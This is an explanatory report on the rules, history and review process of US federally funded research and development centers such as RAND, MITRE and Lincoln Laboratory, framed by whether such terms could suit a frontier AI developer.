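# The rules that bind federally funded research centers, and whether they would suit a frontier AI developer

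## What is a federally funded research center, and what does it give up for its privileges?

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs for a US government agency under special contract rules. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory are FFRDCs. Their staff are not civil servants, but they handle work central to the agency's mission, such as designing nuclear weapons, engineering air defenses and advising the Air Force on strategy. The earliest centers grew out of laboratories that the government paid universities to run during World War II. Until 1967 officials called them Federal Contract Research Centers.

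A federally funded research center gets work without competing for it, a relationship with the government that can last for decades, and access to secret and commercially sensitive information that ordinary contractors do not have. In return, it accepts limits on its customers, products and affiliations and, at the Defense Department, on its size. Whether a similar exchange could bind a frontier AI developer (an organization that trains AI models among the most capable of the day) depends on how each of these terms works in practice.

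### Center, sponsor and operator

The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for federal contracts. Under its codified text, *Part 35* (2026), an FFRDC meets a "special long-term research or development need" that the agency's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet as effectively. These alternatives need only be less effective, not incapable of the work. The head of the sponsoring agency gives final approval. The agency must also set up cost controls, define the center's mission clearly enough to distinguish its work from that of other organizations, and ensure that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the results.

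The sponsor is the agency that funds, manages and monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use. Agencies can share a center, with one as primary sponsor. The operator runs the center under contract and may be a university, a group of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm.

Centers are easy to confuse with the organizations that operate them. The Aerospace Corporation runs a single center that bears its name. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering company, runs six, for sponsors including the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration. The research institute RAND runs four, and MIT, a university, runs Lincoln Laboratory. When a center is part of a larger organization, the FAR requires it to be an identifiable, separate unit, and the limits apply mainly to that unit. For example, the ban on competing for other federal contracts need not extend to the parent organization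 or its other subsidiaries.

Two versions of the FAR text are now in use. In a memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026), the Department of Defense told its contracting officers to follow a plain-language rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, from February 1, 2026. The law firm Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists Part 35 among the rules proposed on September 18, 2026, so the final wording may still change. The definition of a center, the sponsor's role and the five-year limit on agreements are substantively the same in both versions.

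### Three types of center

The Defense Department sorts centers by what they do, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, has adopted the same categories. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, lists 26 research and development laboratories, 10 study and analysis centers and 5 systems engineering and integration centers as of February 2026.

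Lincoln Laboratory is a research and development laboratory, a type of center that develops and prototypes new technology, then passes it to private firms that can produce it. MIT set Lincoln up in 1951 from the remnants of its wartime Radiation Laboratory, according to *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000), a history published by Sandia National Laboratories, itself an FFRDC. Gallo's report mistakenly dates Lincoln's founding to World War II, when only its predecessor existed. One of Lincoln's first tasks was to judge whether SAGE, a complex air defense system, was technically feasible.

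RAND's Project Air Force is a study and analysis center that produces advice. General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, proposed it at the end of 1945 to study air warfare and advise on future trends in air power, especially nuclear weapons. It opened in 1946. Centers of this type, which the public came to know as think tanks, are small compared with the laboratories.

The Aerospace Corporation's center does systems engineering and integration, which means setting the technical requirements for a large system built by many contractors, defining how the parts connect, and testing whether the whole system works. Aerospace took on that job for the Air Force's ballistic missiles in 1960. MITRE's defense center, the National Security Engineering Center, is of the same type, and its origin shows how this work differs from a laboratory's. MIT was willing to assess SAGE but reluctant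 to support its design at the engineering level, so the Air Force created MITRE in the late 1950s to do so.

A systems engineer of this kind has access to the internal work of every contractor on a program and advises the government on what to ask of them. A physics laboratory may never be in that position. The same limits therefore matter more at some centers than at others, though the FAR does not distinguish between the types.

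### The terms of the exchange

The FAR does not match particular privileges to particular limits, but most of them pair off naturally.

| What the center gets | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Work from its sponsor without competition | No bidding against other firms for federal work, except to run an FFRDC; outside customers only with the sponsor's permission; at the Defense Department, a yearly cap on staff time set by Congress |
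| Agreements of up to five years, renewable without a fixed end | A written sponsoring agreement, work only within its mission or special competency, and a review before each renewal |
| Access to government staff and facilities, and to secret data and rival firms' proprietary data | No conflicting interests, full disclosure of its affairs to the sponsor, and no quantity manufacturing unless a statute allows it |
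| Freedom from most civil service pay and hiring rules | Controls on cost, and a plan for any earnings it retains |

The first privilege comes from the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which normally requires agencies to open their contracts to all bidders but lets them skip competition to establish or maintain an essential research or engineering capability at an FFRDC. The second privilege can make a five-year term nearly permanent. The RAND Corporation has operated Project Air Force since 1948, and as Gallo notes, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has run under the same contract since 1964.

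Most of the limits on the centers follow from their access to sensitive data. Suppose two companies are competing to build a radar, and the Air Force wants an outside expert to compare their designs. Neither company will willingly show its drawings and costs to an expert who might build a radar next year, or whose partner might. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office serving Congress, attributes the centers' objectivity to their having "renounced any possibility of selling products to the federal government". MITRE (2025), which operates some of the centers, similarly says that government and industry share sensitive information with them because they do not fear its misuse for competitive advantage. That source is a fact sheet promoting MITRE's own centers, so it is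 better evidence of how the arrangement is supposed to work than of how well it works.

Sources differ on how strict the limits are. The Office of Technology Assessment, writing only about defense centers, listed no profit and no commercial clients among the terms. The FAR is looser on both points. An industrial firm may operate a center, the sponsor may pay a fee on top of costs, and the sponsoring agreement may allow work for profit-making organizations. MITRE says the centers by law cannot manufacture products or compete directly with industry, but it leaves out the exceptions in the table.

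Departments can also be stricter than the FAR. Under the Department of Defense memo, a defense center with a trustee who also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor can receive defense money only if the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy.

### Why agencies wanted such centers

After World War II, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime nuclear laboratories, could have turned their research groups into government laboratories. Both chose not to, according to Dale and Moy, chiefly because most of the scientists did not want to join the military or the civil service. Universities and companies offered more freedom and better salaries. A contractor could match those terms because many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to its staff.

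The centers' freedom from civil service pay scales drew complaints early. The House Appropriations Committee found that contracts with nonprofits were often "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". The Office of Technology Assessment agreed about the motive, calling the difference in pay an intentional feature from the start, and noted that it led to people working side by side on one project at very different salaries. The two disagreed about whether Congress should tolerate the arrangement.

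The early history of RAND helps explain why agencies preferred nonprofits to ordinary companies. Pay does not explain it, because companies could also hire freely. General Arnold gave the RAND contract to Douglas Aircraft, a manufacturer that also sold planes to the Air Force. Douglas soon saw RAND as a liability because it believed the Air Force was favoring other firms in aircraft competitions to look fair. The Air Force thought Douglas was neglecting RAND and making too much money from it. In 1948 the two agreed to part, and a new nonprofit, the RAND Corporation, took over the work.

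A similar problem led to the Aerospace Corporation. In 1954 the Air Force hired the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge to coordinate the companies building its intercontinental missiles. The firm promised not to bid on missile hardware and put the work in a separate nonprofit subsidiary. In 1958 it merged into a larger company, TRW, which meant to compete for defense production while still running that subsidiary. Rival contractors objected despite the promise and the separation, and in 1960 the new, independent Aerospace Corporation replaced the subsidiary.

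Agencies also wanted advice from people who did not report to them. A government engineer or officer may find it hard to criticize equipment that their boss ordered. An outside center has some distance from that chain of command, though the sponsor still pays for most of its work.

The remaining attraction was continuity. Under the FAR, long relationships are meant to help a center attract good staff, stay familiar with its sponsor's needs, and respond quickly to urgent ones. A firm that relies on yearly contracts has less reason to keep a team of specialists together between jobs.

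Some of these reasons have held up better than others. In the 1950s an agency often could not buy the skills anywhere else. By 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, thought that for-profit companies could supply most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. It still saw good reasons to use the centers in many cases, such as avoiding conflicts of interest, handling confidential competitive information and drawing on long experience. The Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members want this work, goes further and argues that since a 2009 reform of weapons buying, many private engineering firms are also free of conflicts.

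Gallo reports both positions, and neither is a measurement. But if the board is right, the case for systems engineering and study centers now depends more on the limits they accept than on rare talent, and a center that dropped those limits would lose much of the reason for having it. The case for the research laboratories is stronger, because many of them have facilities that no private firm could easily replace.

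### How large the system is

Twelve agencies sponsor or co-sponsor the 41 centers. (MITRE's fact sheet of December 2025 gives a total of 42, but Gallo's count is more recent.) The Energy Department has 16, the Defense Department 10 and the National Science Foundation 5. In fiscal year 2024, the federal government supported over $31 billion of research and development (R&D) at the centers. Their share of all federally funded R&D rose from 5 percent in fiscal 1953 to 12 percent in fiscal 1988 and 17 percent in fiscal 2024, while the number of centers has fallen from its peak of 74 in 1969.

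The money is very unevenly spread. These are Gallo's figures for fiscal 2024, in millions of dollars of federally funded R&D spending:

| Center | Operator | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | 1,431.7 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | 1,360.6 |
| Aerospace FFRDC | The Aerospace Corporation | 1,309.8 |
| Project Air Force | RAND | 47.8 |

The first three account for about 85 percent of the $4.8 billion that the Defense Department's ten centers spent. MITRE's six centers together spent about $2.4 billion. The largest center is the Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers nuclear weapons. It spent $4.6 billion, nearly as much as all ten defense centers. At the low end, a center that studies nuclear waste for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent $4.4 million.

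### Two close relatives

The 15 university affiliated research centers, all with Defense Department sponsors, have a similar long-term tie to an agency. Unlike federally funded centers, they must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. A government-owned, contractor-operated facility, or GOCO, is any plant or laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs. The term doesn't imply any particular relationship of trust between the two.

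Official sources have not always distinguished federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) from government-owned, contractor-operated facilities (GOCOs). The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017) classed the centers as a special type of GOCO, while Gallo's 2026 edition of the same report calls them only "contractor-operated". The newer wording is better because not every center is a GOCO. Some Energy Department centers are, but the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that Lincoln was the only defense center that occupied much government-owned or government-leased space, and officials did not always count even Lincoln as a GOCO.

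## How did a collection of separate contracts become one legal category?

Only one of the Defense Department's ten centers in 1995 had started out as an FFRDC, according to *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers in the Mission* (1995), a report by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The other nine grew out of arrangements individual offices made for their own needs, mostly before the term existed. Until 1984, no government-wide policy covered how agencies should set up, use or close such centers. Officials settled disputes as they came up, and several of the limits now in the FAR first appeared as terms in one center's contract or charter.

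### The missile case

The dispute that replaced Ramo-Wooldridge's missile subsidiary with the Aerospace Corporation did more than any other to set the pattern. The Air Force lacked the engineers to direct the missile project itself, so it gave the subsidiary, which became the Space Technology Laboratories (STL) in 1957, both the government's plans and the proprietary data of the companies building the missiles. The arrangement worked well technically. In February 1954 an Air Force committee had concluded that the country could have an intercontinental missile by 1960. The Atlas and Thor missiles both launched successfully before the end of 1957, which the Office of Technology Assessment counts as well ahead of the forecast, although the launches did not mean that the weapons were finished.

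The contract's promise to stay out of missile hardware bound Ramo-Wooldridge but not Thompson Products, the car and aircraft parts supplier that had financed the firm. After the two merged into TRW, the unit with access to every contractor's designs belonged to a company that was partly free to compete with those contractors.

Two committees of Congress investigated the matter between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a nonprofit like RAND. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, wanted the Air Force to hire its own technical staff instead, arguing that coordinating the missile program was a governmental function that no agency could hand to a private body. The House committee rejected that argument. Dale and Moy call this the first time Congress endorsed the role of the centers, and they think a win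 for GAO could have forced many of them into the civil service or the military. That seems likely for centers that supervised other contractors but less obvious for a physics laboratory, because GAO's argument about coordination did not directly apply to one.

TRW then refused to give up STL, so the Air Force could not simply convert it. Instead, at the Air Force's request, a committee of private citizens organized a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which was established on June 3, 1960. Within a week it had a $1 million contract and a $5 million advance, but no staff or buildings. It bought its first facilities from STL and paid STL under a subcontract to keep the work going in the meantime. Aerospace had 15 employees after one month and more than 1,700 after six. Three-quarters of them came from STL, so the remedy changed control of the work much more than it changed the people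 doing it.

Two of Aerospace's founding terms resembled later rules. The Air Force wrote clauses into the manufacturers' contracts giving Aerospace a right of access to their plants, staff and information. It also insisted that Aerospace's charter transfer any remaining assets to the government if the company dissolved.

### The same problem under different rules

The Air Force had run into this kind of conflict twice in the preceding three years. In 1957 RAND was spinning off the division that trained air defense crews and wrote their software. The original plan was to make it a for-profit company, but the Air Force rejected that over possible conflicts of interest. That same year an Air Force planning office gave an advisory contract to Melpar, a firm that sold test equipment to the military. Other companies and the Air Force's own research command objected, and in 1958 RAND helped set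 up a nonprofit, Analytic Services (ANSER), to take over. Both times the work went to an independent nonprofit, but no regulation required the same arrangement in later cases.

The Atomic Energy Commission came to a different conclusion. AT&T ran its Sandia laboratory, and first Monsanto and then Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, without the complaints that the Air Force faced. Dale and Moy attribute the difference to the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited a commercial nuclear weapons industry, so an industrial operator had no market in which to misuse what it learned. A common definition would therefore have to allow companies as operators, as the FAR still does.

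Agencies also disagreed about outside customers. In 1961 Oak Ridge got the commission's permission to study seawater desalination for the Interior Department. The National Association of Manufacturers protested that the project exceeded the commission's charter and that industry should have had a chance to bid. The commissioners dismissed the complaint, and the congressional committee for atomic energy, several of whose members had laboratories in their home states, backed them. Meanwhile, the committees that oversaw the Defense Department were trying to restrain its centers, and in 1964 Congress capped the department's spending on them.

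The centers also had no common rule about what happened to their assets if they dissolved. The Ford Foundation, which had provided RAND's initial funding, would direct where RAND's assets went. MITRE's original charter left that decision to the President of the United States, and Aerospace's left it to the Air Force. The Office of Technology Assessment found that agencies typically settled such questions case by case, including who controlled outsiders' access to a center's studies. It also noted that this freedom left the centers' special function unprotected.

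### The Bell Report

The first broad review came in 1962. President Kennedy had asked David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, to examine how the government contracted for research and development. *Letter to the President of the Senate* (Kennedy, 1962) lists the other participants, including the heads of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA. These were the three largest buyers of research, so they were partly judging their own practice. Kennedy approved the report and sent it to all departments for guidance and action.

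The Bell Report, as the Office of Technology Assessment quotes it, defended mixing public and private work because it "affords the largest opportunity for initiative and the competition of ideas". Bell's group acknowledged critics' complaints that the new nonprofit systems engineers were intruding on private business, but still wanted the partnership to continue. It thought that nonprofit organizations, if "strongly led", could be particularly useful sources of objective advice because they could be independent of both the government and the market.

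A firm that has to compete for contracts on price has a reason to control its salaries. Where the way of awarding contracts did not keep costs down, the group thought the government should apply standards to the contractor's salaries and benefits. The group also proposed that if an organization dissolved, buildings or working capital supplied by the government should be subject to the government's first claim.

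The report discussed the centers only in passing and made no recommendations about them, individually or as a group, so it set no policy for them. Dale and Moy credit it with recommending that centers work on complex technical programs, but the history they cite contains no such recommendation. The closest passage is only an observation that government-owned, contractor-run laboratories seemed effective in some instances.

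The report's main proposal was to raise federal salaries so that agencies could hire and keep first-class scientists themselves rather than rely on contractors. Kennedy urged Congress to pass the reform that session. Bell's group also suggested that the government consider creating "Institutes". Each would be a separate corporation with its own board of regents, answerable to a cabinet officer or agency head but largely free to run its internal affairs. This would in effect have revived the in-house option that GAO had failed to win support for in the missile case, with some of a center's flexibility. In 1969 GAO observed that nobody had acted on the suggestion.

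### A name and a master list

Statisticians named the category before it had any rules. The National Science Foundation, which reports on federal research spending, counted 23 "research centers" in 1950. In the early 1960s, it began calling them Federal Contract Research Centers in its reports. The first list under that name dropped five organizations from the last list of "research centers" and added 19.

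On November 1, 1967, the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated research across agencies, sent its members a memorandum that set criteria for identifying a center and required a master government list. The memorandum did not explain how to run a center. The council also adopted the present name, although Defense Department officials were still using the old one in 1976.

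The Office of Technology Assessment calls the 1967 definition more descriptive than prescriptive, because it fitted most of the centers but not all, and also fitted some organizations that nobody treated as centers. An organization counted as a center if its sponsor reported it for the list. The Logistics Management Institute, a nonprofit that has advised the Pentagon since 1961, was on the list in the list's first year but did not appear again until 1984. In 1982 an information office in the White House searched federal statutes for a definition of "FFRDC" and found none.

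This makes the number of centers harder to interpret than it looks. The first three columns of figures below come from the Office of Technology Assessment, which took them from the foundation's reports and warned of errors and omissions. The last column is the remainder.

| Fiscal year | All centers | Defense | Atomic energy, later Energy | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 66 | 43 | 20 | 3 |
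| 1967 | 45 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| 1968 | 73 | 16 | 19 | 38 |
| 1969 | 74 | 16 | 20 | 38 |
| 1972 | 66 | 13 | 21 | 32 |
| 1973 | 39 | 11 | 21 | 7 |
| 1978 | 35 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| 1984 | 36 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 1995 | 39 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

The number of Defense centers peaked at 43 in 1961. The same history's summary dates the peak to 1972, which must be a mistake, because its table lists 13 for that year. Dale and Moy give a peak of 39 in the early 1960s, but the table doesn't show 39 for any year.

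The total number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969, but that figure probably overstates the growth. The number sponsored by agencies other than Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission rose from 6 to 38 in the year after the memorandum, and fell from 32 to 7 in 1973. Swings this large within a single year look more like changes in what agencies chose to report than like dozens of laboratories opening and closing, although the Office of Technology Assessment attributes the growth to new centers for civilian work.

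The decline at the Defense Department had more tangible causes. The Army and the Air Force had come to see their centers as too academic and slow to respond. Protests against the Vietnam War made military research a liability on campus. In 1971 the House Appropriations Committee told the services to begin phasing out their think tanks, and by September 1972 the Army sponsored no centers. A 1976 department plan reduced the department's total to six.

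Most of the organizations that lost their status as federally funded research centers survived. The applied physics and research laboratories at Johns Hopkins, Penn State and the University of Washington lost it in the 1970s but kept working for the Defense Department as university institutes. The Research Analysis Corporation, the Army's main study center, sold itself to a private company. The rise from six centers to ten in 1984 was also mostly a change in status. Three of the four additions, the Logistics Management Institute and two centers at RAND, reorganized existing work. Only the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University was new.

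### What Policy Letter 84-1 required

The Commission on Government Procurement pushed for actual rules. In 1972 it recommended that the government keep the option of using such centers, provided that agency heads approved each new one, periodically reviewed the need for existing ones, and considered in advance how the sponsorship would end. On April 4, 1984, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the President's budget office, turned these recommendations into Policy Letter 84-1, which replaced the 1967 memorandum. There were then 34 centers, which received more than $4 billion a year in federal money.

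The letter begins with a two-part definition. Under the first part, the organization should carry out or manage research and development, get at least 70 percent of its financial support from the government, work mainly in facilities that the government owns or pays for, and have a long-term relationship with its sponsor under a specific agreement. Routine testing, production, mapping and surveys do not qualify as research. The government must monitor the results directly, but without treating the center's staff as its own employees. These tests apply only "in general", so a sponsor could argue for an exception.

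The second part of the definition covers the center's relationship with its sponsor and clearly reflects the lessons of the 1950s. It gives centers special access to suppliers' data, which the Air Force had arranged for Aerospace one manufacturer at a time. It bars organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business or ties that could bias a center's work or give it an unfair advantage. The sponsor agrees to keep its support reasonably steady. The FAR later adopted most of this part's terms, including disclosure to the sponsor and the limits on outside work.

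To create a center under the FAR, an agency must establish that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively. It must also publish at least three notices of its plans over 90 days, so that anyone who could do the work can object. The steps for creating a center also include requirements for cost controls, government expertise and a clear mission. Aerospace had gone from a subcommittee's recommendation to a signed contract in about nine months, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that speed had outweighed other considerations in its founding.

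Four matters had to be in writing for every center, whether in the contract, in a separate sponsoring agreement or in the agency's own policies:

- the center's purpose, its mission and its role in the agency's work;
- how the relationship would end, including what would happen to assets and debts, with terms of no more than five years at a time;
- the ban on competing for federal work, which applied to formal requests for proposals;
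- whether the center could work for anyone besides its sponsor, and if so for whom and by what procedure.

A sponsor could make the competition ban broader than this minimum. Terms on costs and fees were optional. The letter lists salary structure among the items a sponsor might want to approve in advance, which is about all that remained of the Bell group's argument for pay standards.

A sponsor may give a center only work that fits its mission, and must go through the steps for a new center before changing that mission. Other federal agencies may use the center with the sponsor's permission, but only for work that needs the special relationship. Oak Ridge's desalination project might have been harder to justify under this clause. The limit on quantity production still allows a center to build models and trial versions, which are a normal part of research under the letter.

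Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether other sources could do the work, and how well and how economically the center performs. The head of the agency makes the final decision. If the sponsor no longer needs the center, another agency can take over the sponsorship, but if none does, the sponsor must phase the center out. Existing centers did not have to go through the founding steps. Their sponsors had until September 30, 1984, to check the agreements against the letter and could correct them at the next contract renewal or within five years, whichever came first.

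The full text of the letter, which the Defense Science Board reprinted, requires the parties to define who is responsible for the center's capital, so that they can "readily and equitably" determine ownership when the relationship ends. It does not require a new center's assets to return to the government on dissolution, although the Office of Technology Assessment reports that it does. An agreement that left everything to the operator could satisfy the letter, as long as it was clear and fair. A sponsor that wants the government to have first claim on the assets, as the Bell group favored, still has to negotiate for it.

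### The competition exemption and the move into the FAR

The Competition in Contracting Act followed in July 1984, about three months after the letter. (The Office of Technology Assessment and Dale and Moy both date the act to 1983, which wrongly places it before the letter.) The letter had spelled out the limits of the status, and the act then gave that status a valuable legal privilege, an exception to open competition.

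The exception allows an agency to award a contract directly but doesn't require it to, and the agency must still justify a direct award in writing. The Defense Department chose Carnegie Mellon to run the Software Engineering Institute through a competition, and the Internal Revenue Service also held one for a center it created in 1993. But agencies almost always renewed contracts without competition, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

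The act also had the side effect of making small study contracts with private firms slower to arrange, since a competition adds months before work can start. This gave program managers in a hurry a new reason to turn to a center, whether or not the job needed one. The act also made it much harder for the Defense Department's centers to take on work for other agencies, which they had turned to when defense budgets fell.

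The policy letter gave officials 180 days to write its provisions into the FAR. The regulation did not conform to it until 1990. The text that the Defense Science Board reprinted in 1995 follows the letter closely in most places, but some of the differences matter:

| Subject | Policy Letter 84-1 | FAR text after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The need for a center | A special need that other sources could not meet as effectively when the agency created the center | A special long-term need that other sources cannot meet as effectively |
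| Federal share of funding | 70 percent or more | No figure |
| Facilities | Government generally owns or funds most of them | No test |
| Privileged information | Access, with no statement about using it to compete | The government does not intend the center to use it to compete with the private sector |
| Retained earnings | No provision | The sponsor must provide for identifying them and planning their use |
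| Review before renewal | Need, alternatives, effectiveness and cost | The same, plus objectivity, independence and quick response |

The FAR dropped the tests that an outsider could have checked from an organization's accounts, and it added duties about conduct, which take more judgment to enforce. An organization with large private revenues would have automatically failed the 70 percent test of 1984. Under the FAR, its sponsor would instead have to decide whether those revenues created a conflict of interest.

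Congress also restricted new defense centers. A statute cited in the FAR bars the Defense Department from spending money to operate a center created after June 1, 1986, until 60 days after it has sent Congress a report on the center's purpose and scope. By 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the law barred the department from creating any new centers. The only defense center that opened after 1984, an Army institute at the University of Texas, lost its status in 1993, after about two years.

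## What must a sponsoring agreement say, and does the five-year review have force?

Every sponsoring agreement expires within five years unless the sponsor renews it, and renewal requires a comprehensive review of the center. A center could therefore lose its status at each review, but closures are rare. At the Energy Department, an operator is more likely to lose its laboratory to a rival bidder than to have it close.

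### What the agreement has to cover

Section 35.017-1 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Sponsoring agreements*, lists the minimum contents of a sponsoring agreement. Whatever form the agreement takes, the sponsor must clearly label it as a sponsoring agreement. A sponsor can cover required items in its general policies instead, so the agreement may not contain all the terms that bind the center.

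The Defense Department allows less variety. Its Instruction 5000.77 (Department of Defense, 2018) requires a stand-alone agreement between the sponsor and the operator. The under secretary for research and engineering, whose office runs the department's FFRDC program, must approve each agreement before the department awards a contract. The agreement then becomes part of that contract.

| Item | Minimum for every center | What a defense agreement adds |
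|---|---|---|
| Mission | A statement of purpose and mission | A "core statement" that also lists the center's competencies; the center may do only work that fits it |
| Ending | Terms for orderly termination or nonrenewal and for settling debts | Procedures for ending the contract as well as the agreement |
| Assets | Who is responsible for the center's capital, so that ownership is clear at the end | Nothing of substance |
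| Retained earnings | A way to identify them and a plan for their use | The plan must cover any use for independent research |
| Competition | No bidding against other firms for federal work, except to run an FFRDC | An exception for three research laboratories |
| Non-sponsor work | Whether the center may do any, for whom and by what procedure | No commercial work; the sponsor must approve other outside work before it goes on contract |
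| Length | Five years at most, renewable after a review for up to five more | Nothing of substance |

The mission statement matters most because it limits the work a sponsor may assign, and a vague one would permit almost any assignment. The Congressional Research Service says a poorly defined mission makes it harder to decide which jobs belong at a center and which belong with private firms.

A sponsor that wants to change a center's basic mission must repeat the steps for founding a center. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *Sponsoring agreements* (2016), these include notifying the White House science office. A defense sponsor can make smaller changes to an agreement between reviews and must notify the under secretary within 30 days.

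Instruction 5000.77 also excludes companies from operating defense centers, because it defines the operator as a nonprofit or an educational institution. Outside defense, a company can be the operator, as Leidos Biomedical Research is at the government's cancer research laboratory at Frederick.

The instruction also covers the operator's other business, which may not duplicate or compete with the center's core work, or draw on information that the operator has only because it runs the center. Operators normally may not work for profit-making companies. Universities are exempt from that restriction and, for the sake of academic freedom, don't have to disclose their outside activities. The department may still terminate a university's center if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose.

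### Centers with several sponsors and many customers

A center can have more than one sponsor. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration jointly sponsor MITRE's Center for Enterprise Modernization. With the sponsor's permission, agencies that haven't signed the sponsoring agreement can also send work through the sponsor or contract with the center directly.

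Some centers have many customers. The sponsor of the Software Engineering Institute, the defense center at Carnegie Mellon, surveyed 91 "work sponsors" when it looked into alternatives to the institute. The Defense Department uses that term for any office that pays for a project, including offices outside the department. A work sponsor must justify using a center rather than another source, and the center's primary sponsor must approve the project before it goes on contract.

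The Energy Department manages outside work partly by volume. According to the Congressional Research Service, once outside work exceeds 20 percent of a laboratory's operating budget, the department's Office of Science must examine it in depth before approving more. This is meant to keep work for other customers from crowding out the department's own research.

A sponsor therefore in effect controls other agencies' access to the center, without being its only client. This arrangement lets one agency use expertise that another has built up, but it also makes the five-year review harder, because a center may still be useful to dozens of offices after the need that justified it has faded.

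### The old text and the 2025 rewrite

In late 2026, agencies mostly work from the 2025 rewrite of the FAR rather than the codified text. They have adopted the rewrite through class deviations like the Defense Department's memo. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026), describes that phase as complete and says many agencies are already issuing contracts on the new terms. The government's acquisition website still showed the old wording on a page marked effective March 13, 2026 (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Reviewing FFRDC's*, 2026).

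Formal rulemaking is slower. In June, the President's budget office announced the first of three releases of proposed rules (OMB, 2026). Part 35 came in the second release, with 30 days for public comment. The third was expected before the end of the year, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*.

Most of the rewrite only simplifies the language. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), shows a few changes of substance:

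| Subject | Codified text | 2025 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of a new center | Three notices over 90 days | At least one notice, 90 days or more before the contract action |
| Assets at the end | Terms that let the parties settle ownership "readily and equitably" | Terms that clearly define ownership |
| Privileged information | The government does not intend centers to use it to compete with private firms | Centers must not use it that way |
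| The operator's other business | The competition ban need not apply | The competition ban does not apply |
| Work for other agencies | The sponsor is responsible for keeping it within the center's mission | The work must still fit, but the text no longer makes the sponsor responsible |

The third change tightens the rules, and the others mostly loosen them. The fourth removes the option sponsors had under the old wording to extend the ban to the operator's other business. Defense operators remain under the separate limits in Instruction 5000.77. The last change may matter more than it seems to, since only the sponsor had a clear duty to turn away outside work that didn't belong at the center.

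### The five tests of the comprehensive review

The tests that a sponsor applies before renewing an agreement are almost identical in both versions. The review should:

1. examine whether the technical needs that the center meets still exist, and at what level;
2. consider other ways of meeting them;
3. assess how efficiently and effectively the center meets them, including whether it has stayed objective, independent, quick to respond, current in its field and familiar with the sponsor's needs;
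4. assess whether management keeps the operation cost-effective;
5. determine whether the center still meets the criteria for founding one, and whether its agreement complies with the rules.

The head of the agency still decides, and must offer the center to the other agencies that use it before phasing it out.

None of the tests has a pass mark. The second requires only "consideration" of alternatives, so a sponsor could satisfy it with a few paragraphs. Instruction 5000.77 requires much more of defense sponsors. They must explain why government staff, companies, nonprofits, universities and other centers could not do the work as effectively, and record their reasons for rejecting each alternative. They must also report users' criticisms since the last review and what the center did about them. The review is due at least 90 days before a new contract. It can recommend continuing the center,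 ending it, changing its competencies, or holding a competition to operate it.

The instruction does not make the reviewer independent. The primary sponsor, which has worked with the center for years and depends on it, conducts the review, and the under secretary approves the result. By 2022 the sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's defense center was an official within the under secretary's own organization, which left little separation between reviewer and approver. Those three centers accounted for about 61 percent of federally funded research spending at the department's ten centers in fiscal 2024.

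The Defense Business Board recommended that, every seven to ten years, independent experts examine a center's mission, the quality of its work and the relevance of its expertise. These reviews would be less frequent than the present five-year review, but the reviewers would have less reason to favor renewal.

### How sponsors look for alternatives

The most detailed evidence on the reviews comes from GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022). GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, studied the ten defense centers between June 2021 and July 2022. Its auditors read sponsoring agreements, comprehensive reviews, yearly assessments and the unclassified documents for 11 contracts awarded without competition, and interviewed the officials responsible.

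Every sponsor had looked for alternatives. Four surveyed the offices that use their center, and four did their own analysis. Lincoln's sponsor convened a panel of independent technical experts, who checked whether companies, universities or other laboratories could match Lincoln's research program.

The Navy went furthest in examining alternatives. For its 2021 review of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), it hired an outside firm, which started with 1,645 possible alternatives and narrowed them to 21 based on their record on similar work and their staff's expertise. All 21 could do the work in their own fields, but none had all of CNA's competencies. The Navy concluded that no one else could meet its needs.

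Hardly any rival could pass that test, because after decades of uncompeted work across the Navy's needs, CNA was always likely to be the only organization with exactly that combination of skills. It is harder to tell whether the Navy could have divided the work among several of the 21. There may be good reasons not to, such as the difficulty of coordinating several contractors and giving each of them sensitive data. But the Navy would need separate evidence for those reasons, because a search for one identical replacement doesn't test them.

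Surveys of users have a different weakness, because the respondents have already chosen the center. Of the 91 users of the Software Engineering Institute who responded, some had searched the internet or contacted other providers they knew of and concluded that no feasible alternative existed.

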